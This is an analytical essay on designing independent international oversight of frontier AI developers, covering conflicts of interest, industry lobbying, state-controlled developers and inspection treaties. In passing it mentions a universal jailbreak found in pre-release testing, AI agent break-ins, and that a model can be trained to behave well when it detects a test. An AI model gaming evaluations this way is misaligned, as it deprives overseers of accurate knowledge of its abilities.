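The UN's scientific panel on AI, which the General Assembly created in 2025 to summarise research, relies mainly on disclosure to stay independent. Its 40 members must declare their financial, professional and personal interests, and no more than two may share a nationality or affiliation. The panel is too new for anyone to judge how well these rules work.

In a 2006 study in *JAMA*, Lurie and colleagues examined 221 meetings of the outside experts who advise the FDA, the American drug regulator. At least one expert disclosed a conflict of interest in 73 per cent of the meetings, but only 1 per cent of the experts stepped aside. Excluding everyone with a conflict would have made most votes less favourable to the drug, but would not have changed which side had the majority. In 2014 the economist Genevieve Pham-Kanter found that experts with ties only to the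 drug's maker tended to favour it, while those who also had ties to its competitors did not. An AI agency might therefore start by excluding people who own shares in, or receive money from, only one developer. It could then keep some experts who have worked with several.

Waiting periods restrict the jobs that staff can take for a time after they leave an agency. In 2019 Adam Farkas, executive director of the European Banking Authority, accepted a post as head of a lobby group for large banks. EU rules allowed the authority to forbid the move, but it approved the move with conditions. The European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU bodies, concluded in 2020 that the authority should have forbidden it. Officials may be reluctant to enforce such rules against their colleagues, so an outside panel should probably decide these cases.

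Waiting periods have serious drawbacks in a field that moves as fast as AI. A two-year wait is longer than the useful life of most frontier models, and an engineer who spends it away from the field may have little to offer afterwards. Britain's AI Security Institute hired its chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, from Google DeepMind. A ban on recent lab employees would have kept him out. The agency could instead hire such people but require them to sell their shares and bar them from working on their former employer's models. When they left, it could pay them during a shorter waiting period.

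Publishing contacts and drafts has fewer drawbacks. European commissioners have published their meetings with lobbyists since late 2014, but some lobbying happens outside meetings. In May 2025 an EU court overturned the Commission's refusal to give *The New York Times* text messages between Ursula von der Leyen and the head of Pfizer. The Commission had said it did not have them, and the court found its explanation inadequate. The agency would have to log messages and calls as well. If it also published successive drafts with companies' comments, outsiders could see which changes followed which requests, something they still can't do for the EU's technical standards on AI. Developers would say less in writing if everything became public, so the agency would need to withhold real secrets.

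### Paying for an opposing side

Regulators often get better results by cooperating with a firm than by prosecuting it for every breach, but outsiders can't easily tell sensible leniency from capture. In *Responsive Regulation* (1992), the legal scholars Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite therefore propose giving a public-interest group all the information the regulator has, a seat in negotiations and the same right to take the firm to court. The group could then act if the regulator let a serious breach pass. Because the firm might try to capture the group too, other groups should be able to compete for its place.

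No large regulator seems to have adopted the whole scheme, but some have adopted parts of it. Since the 1980s, California has made utilities compensate consumer groups that contribute substantially to decisions on electricity and gas prices, and the utilities recover the money from their customers. The EU helps fund consumer, environmental and trade union organisations that take part in setting technical standards. The funding helps these groups participate, but they have less say than the firms because they can comment and appeal but not vote.

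For an AI agency, the main drawback would be weaker secrecy. A group that saw a developer's unredacted test results could leak them, by accident or on purpose, and each extra reader would make them easier for foreign spies to steal. To reduce that risk, the agency could clear a few experts from each group and let them read the material on its premises. These experts would slow down negotiations, but they could also notice when someone had removed a test from a draft.

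### Testers and computers of its own

Columbia professor Steven Cohen told Newsweek that it was important to have expertise that AI companies do not own (Stanton, 2026, *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*). Britain's institute, which has such expertise, received OpenAI's GPT-5.5 before launch, found a universal jailbreak (a way past the safeguards that works on many kinds of request) and published the result (Gadinis, 2026, *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*).

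American aviation shows the danger of relying on a company's own staff to certify its products. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) let Boeing employees do much of the work of certifying the 737 MAX. Two of the aircraft crashed, in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. In 2020 a congressional investigation blamed Boeing for withholding information and the FAA for inadequate oversight. The case is relevant to AI because the Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) describes Anthropic's proposed testing regime as modelled on the FAA.

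In its June framework, Anthropic (2026) accepts that government evaluators could eventually replace private ones. An international agency would have to pay salaries close to the labs' and buy or borrow a large cluster of chips. To test a model on its own machines, it would also need a copy of the weights, and holding them would make its data centre an attractive target for thieves. Testing on the developer's machines avoids that risk but lets the developer see which tests the agency runs.

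### The dispute over Amodei's outline

The companies that most need independent oversight are also helping to design it. On 30 November, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, outlined five elements of an American law on frontier AI:

1. Companies would assess the risks whenever they began training a frontier model or using one internally, and disclose serious incidents.
2. Government agencies, or testers they license, would test the models. The government could block a release, internal use or training if the risk to the public was unacceptable.
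3. Every frontier company would have to admit embedded evaluators.
4. A speed limit would prevent AI from improving itself without human involvement. For example, companies might wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.
5. A further rule would moderate how fast capabilities advance across the industry.

Amodei argued that nobody should rely on self-regulation, because a single company that defects can put the public at risk.

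David Sacks, a venture capitalist who co-chairs President Trump's science and technology council, called the plan "regulatory capture". He argued that it would impose "fixed costs that big labs can absorb" (VandeHei and Allen, *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*, 2026) and would not work for the many small custom models that businesses use. He also objected to a proposed threshold of 10²⁵ training operations, about a hundredth of what leading models use (EconoTimes, *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*, 2026). In October he had been less hostile, writing that some of Anthropic's ideas could be reasonable for "true frontier companies" (24/7 Wall St., *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns*, 2026). He prefers product liability to government approval (Constantin, *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*,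 2026).

Amodei's essay answers part of this concern, because it takes two positions that a company using regulation only to protect itself would be unlikely to take. In passages that Mowshowitz (2026) quotes and endorses in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Amodei argues that companies should stay liable for harm even if they comply with the new law, but that liability alone is not enough. He also wants states to be free to go further than Congress in most areas. VandeHei and Allen note that safety advocates have long worried about small models that people can download and modify.

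Critics who want stricter rules have a better case that Anthropic tried to protect itself. In October Politico obtained a draft bill that the company had been showing to members of Congress. Under the bill, the government could have blocked a model only if it posed an imminent risk of harm above California's threshold of 50 people killed or seriously injured, or $1 billion in damage. Labs could have paid their own evaluators as long as the payment did not depend on the results (Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026)). According to Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, evaluators could have certified themselves, and the Commerce Department could never have set standards for them. To block a model, the department would have had to persuade a court that was required to consider the harm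 to the developer.

Anthropic's June framework had suggested much stronger safeguards than its draft bill, including licences for evaluators, a common fund to pay them, and random assignment of the best ones to developers. Anthony Cimino, who runs the company's federal affairs team, replied that the draft did not include everything the company wanted and that the company would revise the limits on state law. He defended a meaningful legal test for blocking a model because the government could abuse that power. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, objects that an evaluator chosen by the lab might be the government's only source of information inside the lab. Amodei's November outline is considerably tougher than the draft, which suggests that publicity helped.

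### Which provisions would favour the leaders

Sacks is right that testing and reporting have fixed costs, but whether those costs would protect Anthropic from start-ups depends on which companies have to pay them. The June framework would cover only developers that train models with more than 10²⁵ operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. The table applies three possible thresholds to four hypothetical companies, assuming the largest training run uses 10²⁷ operations.

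| Company | Over 10²⁵ operations | Over 10²⁵, plus Anthropic's money test | Over a tenth of the largest run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading lab: 10²⁷ operations, $20 billion in revenue | Covered | Covered | Covered |
| Start-up: 3 × 10²⁵ operations, $60 million in revenue, $200 million on research | Covered | Exempt | Exempt |
| Open-weight developer: 3 × 10²⁶ operations, $100 million in revenue, $600 million on research | Covered | Exempt | Covered |
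| Small lab with an efficient method: 5 × 10²⁴ operations, $20 million in revenue, $50 million on research | Exempt | Exempt | Exempt |

The money test largely answers Sacks's objection about start-ups, but it exempts the open-weight developer, whose model anyone could download and strip of its safeguards. A threshold that rises with the largest training run would cover that developer today, but in a year or two it might exempt an equally dangerous model. Only a test of what models can do would reliably catch a dangerous model from a small lab. The agency could give small developers a short, free screening test funded by a levy on the largest labs, which would reverse the cost advantage that worries Sacks.

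Businesses that customise someone else's model need a separate rule. Under the European Commission's guidelines, such a business generally takes on the duties of a model provider only if the customisation uses more than a third of the compute used to train the original model. A similar rule would exempt nearly all the custom models Sacks mentioned.

Other parts of Amodei's plan might help incumbents more than the testing would. The industry-wide limit could preserve the labs' current ranking if it allowed each lab to improve only at a fixed rate from its current level. A common ceiling, like the shared limits that OpenAI's leaders proposed on the same day, would let smaller labs catch up. Amodei also wants a crackdown on distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a rival's model. That would make dangerous capabilities harder to steal, but it would also protect the leading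 labs from cheaper competitors.

### A standards board, and capture by governments

Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, proposes that an independent board write the standards and outside auditors check that labs follow them. He takes the idea from accounting. Professional bodies founded an international standards committee in 1973, and it remained a club until the US Securities and Exchange Commission refused to recognise its rules unless the committee changed. In 2001 a new board replaced it, with full-time members who gave up their ties to firms and drew salaries from a separate foundation. Since 2009 a group of public authorities has been able to veto appointments to the foundation. More than 140 jurisdictions have now made the board's standards mandatory without a treaty.

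The accounting board's record is good but not perfect. In 2001 an Arthur Andersen partner wrote in an email that Enron was considering a donation to the foundation and wanted to know whether donating would bring access to the standard-setting process. Enron apparently never donated, but the email shows why a board should not depend on voluntary gifts. In October 2008, under pressure from European governments, the board skipped its usual consultation and let banks reclassify some assets to avoid reporting losses on them.

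AI would be harder to standardise than accounting, because accountants had centuries of practice to draw on and AI evaluators, as Cotra points out, still lack settled methods. Gadinis also argues that the EU's AI Act copied companies' existing governance almost intact. He means this as encouragement, but a board that wrote down what labs already do could copy their omissions too. The board would also have no power to stop a dangerous training run, so governments would still have to enforce its standards.

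Gadinis prefers a board because an American regulator would answer to the president. He writes that every federal agency except the Federal Reserve has done so since the Supreme Court's decision in *Trump v. Slaughter* in June 2026. A president could use such a regulator to punish a lab that had displeased him or spare one that had supported him.

Governments could also force out the head of an international agency. In April 2002 the United States, which paid about a fifth of the OPCW's budget, accused its director-general, José Bustani, of mismanagement and persuaded members to dismiss him. Bustani attributed his removal to his efforts to bring Iraq into the chemical weapons treaty. An international tribunal ruled the dismissal unlawful the following year and awarded him compensation, but the OPCW had already replaced him.

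An AI agency could give its director a fixed term and require an independent tribunal to confirm any dismissal before it took effect. It could also cap each member's share of the budget and keep enough in reserve to operate for a year without its largest contributor. These rules would make an incompetent director harder to remove and require members to pay more in advance. The rules also would not stop a powerful government from leaving.

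## Developers owned or directed by a state

A government may own the developer that an agency is supposed to check, or it may steer the developer without owning any shares. Most cases fall in between. The data company WireScreen argues in *Built and Owned* (2026) that asking whether China's leading AI start-ups are private or state-owned is too crude. The same is true of developers elsewhere.

### Signs of state control

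Share ownership is the easiest sign of state control to measure, but it is easy to misread. None of the 13 direct shareholders of Moonshot's Beijing company is a government body. But when WireScreen traced the funds among them back to their own investors, it found 18 government bodies that together held 18.1 per cent. The largest of these, the national pension fund, holds 7.4 per cent and may only want a good return.

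A state can gain influence over a company's board while owning few of its shares. In 2021 a state-backed firm bought 1 per cent of a Beijing subsidiary of ByteDance, TikTok's parent company, and gained the right to appoint one of the subsidiary's three directors. An agency should therefore ask who chooses the board, whether any small shareholder has special rights, and whether party or security officials work inside the company. In China a Communist Party cell is weak evidence of state direction by itself, because the party's rules call for one wherever three members work together.

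State finance and state contracts give a government influence if the company could not easily replace the money. The last sign of state direction is whether the government has the legal power to give the company orders, and whether the company can challenge them in court. Legal power probably deserves the most weight, since a government with enough of it doesn't need the other forms of influence.

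### DeepSeek, Humain and OpenAI

DeepSeek grew out of a Chinese hedge fund. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, had an 81.6 per cent interest in its main company in August 2026, according to WireScreen. A national AI fund held only 0.28 per cent, but it was reportedly the only outside investor with a vote. The commercial investors in the same round had to keep their stakes for five years.

DeepSeek then raised nearly $16 billion in a second round, partly from state-backed institutions, according to The Information's *Behind DeepSeek's $16 Billion Funding*. Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Adds Multiple Industrial, Financial Investors in New Fundraiser* reports that the investors, including the state-owned operators China Mobile and China Telecom, invested through a vehicle that holds 17.3 per cent of DeepSeek. China Mobile contributed about 7.7 per cent of the round, which would give it roughly 1.3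 per cent of DeepSeek. If all the shares in the round were newly issued, Liang would still own about two thirds of the company.

DeepSeek is privately owned, but its leading staff need official approval to travel abroad, according to Bloomberg Law's *China Expands Travel Curbs to Top AI Talent at Private Firms* (2026). In September the Chinese government extended this requirement to the spouses and children of some AI executives, as InternetUA's *Побоюються витоку технологій. Влада Китаю обмежує виїзд із країни* (2026) reports, citing Bloomberg. New rules that month also allowed exit bans on people who endanger industrial or technological security, according to The New Indian Express' *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (2026). China also reviewed Meta's purchase of Manus and ordered the deal undone, according to InternetUA.

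Nye and Sun (2026), in *PRC Tech Firms Practice Proactive Alignment*, argue that Chinese AI companies now adopt the state's priorities before anyone tells them to. Their strongest evidence concerns state funding. Shanghai, for instance, has offered 6 billion yuan (about $870 million) in vouchers that can cover the full cost of renting computing power. Their evidence about companies' motives is weaker. They count DeepSeek's decision to publish its models under a very permissive licence as alignment, although it went well beyond what any policy required and the company may simply have wanted users and a good reputation among engineers. DeepSeek also depended less on public compute than most companies, because its parent fund had bought roughly 10,000 advanced chips with its own money before the main US export controls.

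The Chinese military also uses DeepSeek's models, but private suppliers have won much of that business, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems*. Since anyone can download the weights, a supplier can build a military system on them without paying DeepSeek. Military use is therefore poor evidence that the company depends on military contracts.

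Humain is much closer to the state. Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund, the Public Investment Fund, owns Humain and launched it in May 2025 to build data centres and Arabic-language models. Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman, who is also prime minister, chairs both the company and the fund. Humain is not a frontier developer, but it has the money to become one if it can get the chips. The US government controls that supply, and in November 2025 it approved the sale of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips to Humain, with security and reporting conditions.

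OpenAI is not state-owned. When it restructured in October 2025, its nonprofit foundation held about 26 per cent, Microsoft held about 27 per cent, and the US government held nothing. Its best-known state-backed investor is MGX, an Abu Dhabi investment company. Paul Nakasone, a retired general who used to run the National Security Agency (NSA), joined the board in 2024, but OpenAI chose him. In June 2025 the company won a defence contract worth up to $200 million, less than 2 per cent of its revenue that year.

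The US government has strong legal powers over OpenAI. It can restrict who uses a model, as it did with Anthropic in June, and under the Defense Production Act of 1950 it can make companies put its orders first. But American companies can resist. In early 2026 Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and the company sued the government.

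| Sign of state control | DeepSeek | Humain | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shares | Weak, but growing | Very strong | None found |
| Special votes | Possible | Not needed | None known |
| Board appointments | Unknown | Very strong | Weak |
| Party or security presence | Probable | Unknown | Weak |
| State finance | Moderate | Very strong | Weak |
| State contracts | Unclear | Probably strong | Weak to moderate |
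| Power to command | Very strong, with little protection from courts | Very strong, with little protection from courts | Strong, but courts can intervene |

An agency that looked only at the first row would treat DeepSeek and OpenAI similarly, but the last row better indicates what would happen if a government told either company to turn inspectors away.

### The cryptography pause

In early December 2026 the press reported that the NSA, which makes and breaks codes for the US government, had asked leading American labs to pause their AI research on cryptography. The labs had told the government they were making unexpectedly fast progress on the mathematics behind encryption. Intelligence officials feared, among other things, that China might steal the work, according to *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026).

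It is unclear which companies paused. Two unnamed sources told Reuters that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic all had. They said that Google's work had nearly stopped in November, and one said that Anthropic's had been on hold since October (The Jerusalem Post's *NSA weights restrictions on AI code-breaking work*). VandeHei could not establish whether every lab had complied. Anthropic and OpenAI announced no pause in their joint statement of 5 December (Anthropic, 2026). They said that they had separately found weaknesses in some widely used cryptography, promptly reported them to the government, consulted it closely on what to disclose and when, and restricted access to the findings. But they also cited the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's view that slowing legitimate research won't stop adversaries from making similar discoveries, which would be an odd view to endorse if they had paused willingly.

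If the reports are right, the NSA changed the research plans of three rival companies without owning shares in them or publishing an order. This does not prove that the NSA controls them. A company may choose to follow a request it agrees with, and Sam Altman said on a podcast that the government was right to decide how such sensitive work is done. Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon is a better test of control, because the company thought the government was wrong and refused.

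The pause may also be part of a wider practice. VandeHei reports that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows, and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several of them. This would amount to an unpublished licensing system, and an international agency could not tell whether the government had held a model back because it was dangerous or to keep its abilities secret.

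### Where the law draws the line

State ownership alone does not make a company's conduct attributable to the state under international law. To decide whether a company is exercising governmental authority, the International Law Commission gives more weight to which powers the law grants the company, their purpose, and how far the company answers to the government for using them. If a decree put Humain in charge of screening travellers at the border, the screening would be attributable to Saudi Arabia.

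Members of the World Trade Organization (WTO) have fought over a similar question. Its subsidy rules cover support from a government or "any public body". American officials treated Chinese state-owned steelmakers as public bodies because the state held a majority of their shares, so cheap steel from them could count as a subsidy to the manufacturers that bought it. In 2011 the WTO's Appellate Body rejected this reasoning. It held that a public body must possess, exercise or be vested with governmental authority, and that majority ownership doesn't prove this. It still accepted that China's state-owned banks were public bodies, citing evidence that their lending carried out government policy.

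The United States objected that this test let state companies off too easily. That was one of its reasons for blocking new appointments to the Appellate Body, which has been unable to hear appeals since December 2019. The objection has some force, because the best evidence that a company exercises state authority is usually in government files, which the government has good reason to withhold. An AI agency would have the same problem if it had to prove state control before it could act.

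The subsidy rules also apply when a government "entrusts or directs" a private company to do its work. In a 2005 case about Korean memory chips, the Appellate Body wrote that this would usually involve some form of threat or inducement. For the cryptography pause, it is more useful to ask whether the labs faced a threat or inducement than who owns them. The labs want government contracts and freedom from further export orders, and apparently need official approval for some unreleased models, so a polite request from the NSA may influence them a good deal.

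State immunity raises a different problem, because it generally prevents one country's courts from judging another government's sovereign acts. An American law of 1976 extends this protection to companies that are directly majority-owned by a foreign state, but not to their commercial activities. Courts decide whether an activity is commercial by looking at what the state did, regardless of why. In 1992 the US Supreme Court held that Argentina had acted commercially when it issued bonds, even though it was trying to manage a currency crisis.

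The Public Investment Fund, which owns Humain, tried this defence in 2023, when it claimed immunity from demands for documents in a lawsuit between the PGA Tour and LIV Golf, a league the fund finances. A federal court in California ruled that financing a golf league was a commercial activity and ordered the fund to comply. The fund appealed, but the tours settled before the appeals court ruled.

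Selling access to an AI model is at least as commercial as running a golf league, so a state-owned developer would probably lose if it claimed immunity from a fine. Collecting the fine could be harder. Courts are more reluctant to let anyone seize a foreign state's property than to rule against the state, and they almost never allow the seizure of military property. An AI treaty could remove much of the doubt if its members waived immunity in advance for any developer the agency regulates.

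### Who inspects a government's own developer

Regulating companies through states works badly when the regulator and the developer have the same boss. Mohammed bin Salman chairs the Saudi authority for data and AI as well as Humain, so if the agency asked Saudi Arabia to investigate the company, one part of his government would report on another. Governments do sometimes investigate companies they favour, but they have less reason to look hard for dangers that fall mainly on foreigners. According to a Gizmodo report relayed by InternetUA, China's internet regulator has been looking into suspicions that DeepSeek and Moonshot passed users' queries to Anthropic's Claude. The suspected harm in that case was to China's own interests.

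Direct regulation avoids having a state inspect itself, but a government can still obstruct it, even without owning any of the company. One way is to declare the evidence secret. The NSA is considering a rule that would require security clearances for sensitive AI work on cryptography, and another that would give the NSA the first look at significant findings (The Jerusalem Post). A foreign inspector would be very unlikely to get an American clearance. China could also obstruct regulation by refusing to let a DeepSeek engineer travel to a hearing.

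The simplest remedy is to put the same duties on every developer above a threshold, whoever owns it. The EU's AI Act already defines a model provider broadly enough to include a public authority, and the Seabed Authority signs exploration contracts with state enterprises as well as private companies. Under the same duties, the agency could demand Humain's test results without first arguing about who controls Humain. The penalties would still need to differ. A fine hurts a state-owned developer less because the state can reimburse it, so the agency would do better to restrict the developer's sales or chip supply.

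Governments would insist on an exception for defence. The law of the sea exempts ships that a state uses only for non-commercial government service, but port inspectors may board a state-owned container ship like any other. That works because a ship usually does one job at a time. An AI model can answer a student's question and plan an air strike in the same minute. If any military use exempted the whole model, a developer could escape inspection by signing one defence contract. A better rule would exempt only the military use and let inspectors examine how the developer trained and tested the underlying model. That rule would still not cover models that a government trains entirely in secret, and the United States and China are unlikely to join a treaty that does.

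Another remedy is to send inspectors from other states. Argentina and Brazil, whose largely government-run nuclear programmes had made them suspicious of each other, set up a joint inspectorate in 1991. Each country's inspectors check the other's plants, and they have both the expertise to notice a false answer and a strong reason to look for one. The IAEA also inspects both countries, which reduces the risk that they will go easy on each other.

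Even under inspection, states have kept some technology secret. In 2004 Brazil refused to let IAEA inspectors see the centrifuges at its enrichment plant in Resende, saying it had to protect its technology. After months of argument, the two sides agreed that inspectors would see the pipes and valves around the machines but not the machines themselves. That was enough because inspectors could measure the uranium going in and coming out. Similarly, a state might let foreign inspectors run their own tests on an AI model and check the computing logs without seeing the weights or the training methods. But a developer can train a model to behave well when it detects a test, and nobody can measure a model's abilities as reliably as an inspector can weigh uranium.

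The two remedies work better together because equal duties give the agency a right to the evidence, and foreign inspectors make it harder for a government to hide what its own developer has done. American and Chinese labs would probably object to inspectors from each other's countries. If states could reject individual inspectors in advance, as they can under the Chemical Weapons Convention, the agency could start with people from countries that neither side objects to. Most of those countries have no frontier developer, so their inspectors would first need to train abroad.

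## Why governments resist outside oversight of their own AI companies

A government can bar foreign inspectors from a private AI developer almost as easily as from one it owns. The United States openly rejects outside authority over its AI companies. China supports international oversight but has not offered to open its labs to inspectors. Governments resist for six main reasons: AI's military and intelligence value, trade secrets, economic gain, constitutional limits on delegating power, distrust of rivals, and company lobbying.

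### The Security Council meeting of 23 September 2026

As president of the UN Security Council, France called the Council's first meeting specifically on the safety of increasingly capable AI, Stanciuc (2026) reports in *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk*. At the meeting, the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic asked for shared standards, but the United States, where both companies are based, rejected new global structures.

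Altman said the most important decisions "cannot be made by labs in San Francisco alone" (BNN Bloomberg, *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful*, 2026). He wanted common standards for measuring capabilities and risks, fast incident reporting, and secure channels for sharing newly found vulnerabilities (Xinhua, *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI*, 2026). Amodei proposed starting with agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons. He also wanted common safety tests, a notification system for serious incidents, and ways for states to assess frontier models and verify commitments.

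*Professor Yoshua Bengio's speech at the UN Security Council* went further, calling for licences and compulsory liability insurance. Bengio, the computer scientist who co-chairs the UN's scientific panel on AI, also said developers should have to show independent experts that a system is safe to train and to deploy. News reports of the meeting do not mention Altman or Amodei asking for an international body that could fine their companies or stop their training runs.

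Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, replied that worries about control were no reason to pause AI or "constrain it with new global governance structure", according to ABC News' *Tech leaders to UN* (2026). He had taken much the same position at the Council in September 2025, in a speech that the Lexington Institute's sympathetic *Kratsios On AI* describes as a refusal to let the UN dictate American AI policy. In February 2026 he said that AI could not bring a brighter future under "bureaucracies and centralised control", according to SpaceDaily's *US 'totally' rejects global AI governance* (2026). The American position therefore predates the break-ins by AI agents in the summer of 2026, which did not change it.

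China's ambassador, Fu Cong, warned against "digital hegemony" and wanted every country to be free to choose its own AI technology. China also called on technology companies to accept public regulation and oversight, according to The News International's *UN security council hears AI warning from tech leaders* (2026). That could mean oversight by an international regulator or by China's own regulators. Zhang (2026) reported in *China's AI firms DeepSeek, Moonshot invited to attend UN Security Council meeting* that the two Chinese developers were expected to brief the Council, but Xinhua's reports list neither among the speakers. China risks little by supporting oversight as long as the United States is certain to block it.

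The British foreign secretary, Ed Miliband, agreed with the company heads that governments could not rely on them to prevent a disaster. He promised to make control of AI central to Britain's G20 presidency in 2027 and to seek a single set of global standards. The G20 is a sensible place to try, since the United States and China are both members. But it works by consensus and has no inspectors, so it could agree on standards but not check whether companies meet them. Britain also has less to lose from outside oversight than the United States, since it has little control over any leading lab except Google DeepMind.

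### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

*The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that the two countries held their first dialogue on AI. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had proposed that they notify each other of AI incidents that affect national security, and the Center on International Cooperation describes the outcome as a narrow deal on AI incidents. But the day after the meeting, Trump wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that "Our guardrail is the DOJ!", meaning the US Justice Department.

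Trump and Xi Jinping met again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said they had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were needed but gave no details, Catherine Thorbecke (2026) writes in *The AI arms race has a new front*. Bessent said they had also agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. No written statement from the talks included that agreement, according to Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026). None of these steps would let an outsider inspect a company.

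### Military secrets and trade secrets

An inspector who learns what an unreleased model can do also learns something about the armed forces and spy agencies that may use it. This is a serious objection, but governments have let military rivals inspect private companies before. Under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987, Soviet and later Russian inspectors monitored a private company's rocket-motor plant in Magna, Utah, until 2001. American inspectors did the same at a missile factory in Votkinsk, Russia. Both teams stayed at the gates and checked what came out, so they saw little of how the factories worked.

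An AI agency could not work the way missile inspections did, because a model can leave a data centre over a cable. Its inspectors would have to look at computing logs and test the models, which would reveal more than missile inspections did. The military objection to inspection is therefore stronger for AI.

Concern about trade secrets has also helped to defeat an inspection regime. In July 2001 the United States rejected a draft inspection protocol for the biological weapons treaty, citing risks to national security and confidential business information. The drug industry had lobbied against inspections, but the American chemical industry supported the Chemical Weapons Convention, partly because it restricts trade with non-members. The industry estimated that it could lose up to $600 million a year in sales if the United States stayed out. Companies seem to worry less about secrecy when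 refusing inspection would cost them money.

The leading labs have already shown sensitive material to outside evaluators they accepted. They probably worry about who the inspector is, and a right to reject individual inspectors would help.

### Economic gain and constitutional limits

Kratsios told the Council that the United States wanted its allies and partners to share in AI's benefits. It also wants them to buy American AI, and in July 2025 Trump ordered a programme to promote AI exports. Inspections could delay new models and make them more expensive. But American companies would not necessarily be at a disadvantage if every frontier developer faced the same inspections. Roytburg points out that strict testing rules might even suit well-funded labs such as OpenAI and Anthropic.

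Economic interests also help explain who wants oversight. Most of the leaders who signed the Call for Control have no frontier developer at home, so their countries would gain safety while other countries' companies bore most of the cost. Some poorer countries worry that safety measures would restrict their access to technology. Pakistan belongs to the AI cooperation organisation that China launched in July with 29 countries. Its foreign minister warned the Council that safety measures "must not become instruments of denial of technology".

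Constitutional limits are an obstacle to direct regulation. In 2006 a federal appeals court in Washington held that American judges could not enforce as law the decisions that members of the Montreal Protocol, the treaty on the ozone layer, had made after the United States ratified it. This was partly because enforcing them would raise constitutional doubts about delegating lawmaking to an international body. Norway's constitution allows parliament to transfer limited powers to an international organisation, but only by a three-quarters majority.

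These limits are a weaker argument against oversight in general. Congress could empower a national regulator to issue binding orders that the agency recommends. The United States joined the Chemical Weapons Convention even though it put its own limits on inspections. A government that wanted an AI agency could probably find a constitutional way to work with it.

### What companies lobby for

Lobbying by OpenAI and Anthropic cannot easily explain why the United States rejected something their leaders had publicly asked for. But the industry is divided. Roytburg reports that Mark Zuckerberg of Meta did not share the other company heads' view. In August 2025, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and others committed more than $100 million to Leading the Future, a political group that opposes AI laws at the U.S. state level. Anthropic gave $20 million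 to an opposing group in February 2026.

A company can also safely ask the UN for global standards that it does not expect to get, while resisting a national law that might pass. Anthropic's draft bill was much weaker than its public proposals. Lobbying is probably not the main reason for the American refusal, though, because the Trump administration's dislike of international bodies goes well beyond AI. In 2025 it announced that it was leaving the World Health Organization, UNESCO and the Paris climate agreement.

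### Two states that fear going first

Governments have good reason to distrust rivals' promises. In the 1970s the Soviet Union joined the biological weapons treaty, which had no inspectors, and secretly ran a huge germ-weapons programme for years afterwards.

Suppose two states, A and B, have frontier AI developers and must each decide whether to admit inspectors. If neither does, both score 0. If both do, each scores 4, because the added safety is worth more than the lost secrets and time. If only A does, B scores 2 and A scores −5, because A slows down and reveals its methods while B pulls ahead.

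| | B admits inspectors | B refuses |
|---|---|---|
| A admits inspectors | A: 4, B: 4 | A: −5, B: 2 |
| A refuses | A: 2, B: −5 | A: 0, B: 0 |

If state A thinks state B will admit inspectors with probability *p*, admitting them is worth 4*p* − 5(1 − *p*) to A, and refusing is worth 2*p*. Admitting them is better only if *p* is above 5/7, or about 71 per cent. Both states would prefer mutual inspection to none, but if each thinks the other is only 60 per cent likely to admit inspectors, both will refuse.

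Simultaneous entry removes the risk of going first. The treaty would take effect only once both states had ratified it, and inspectors would enter both countries on the same day. If B backed out, A would bar inspectors from its labs too, and both would score 0. Signing is then worth 4*p* to A and refusing is worth 0, so A should sign if there is any chance that B will.

But B could open its declared labs and hide another one. Suppose that B scores 6 if it cheats undetected, because A slows down believing that B has too, and −2 if inspectors catch it and other states impose sanctions. If the chance of detection is *d*, B's expected score from cheating is 6(1 − *d*) − 2*d*, or 6 − 8*d*. B scores 4 if it is honest, so honesty is better for B if *d* is above 25 per cent. If B is too powerful for anyone to punish, and being caught only reduces its score to 0, *d* has to be above 33 per cent. Imperfect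 verification can therefore deter cheating, although A still loses badly if B cheats anyway and inspectors miss it.

None of this helps if A's leaders expect to win an unrestricted race and value that at 5, because they would then prefer no inspection to mutual inspection. Kratsios's speeches suggest the Trump administration is closer to this view than to the fear of going first.

Timing has mattered in past negotiations. In 1946 the United States proposed international control of atomic energy but would give up its bombs only after the controls were working. The Soviet Union wanted a ban on the bombs first, and the talks failed. A treaty can also stall if it has to wait for many states. The 1996 nuclear test ban treaty cannot enter into force until 44 named states have ratified it, and 30 years later it is still not in force. An AI treaty might do better to wait only for the United States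 and China.

Governments sometimes accept outside oversight before their rivals do. In April 1997 the US Senate removed a condition that would have delayed American membership of the Chemical Weapons Convention until Russia joined. Russia ratified the treaty about six months later.

### Whether direct regulation provokes more resistance

Direct regulation would take more control from a home government than a treaty that binds only states. The government could no longer decide what its developers told the agency, and a developer might receive conflicting orders from the agency and the government. Russia told the Council that states should decide on controls nationally and that talks should stay between governments, according to Xinhua's Chinese-language report of the meeting. The US-China incident deal is also between governments.

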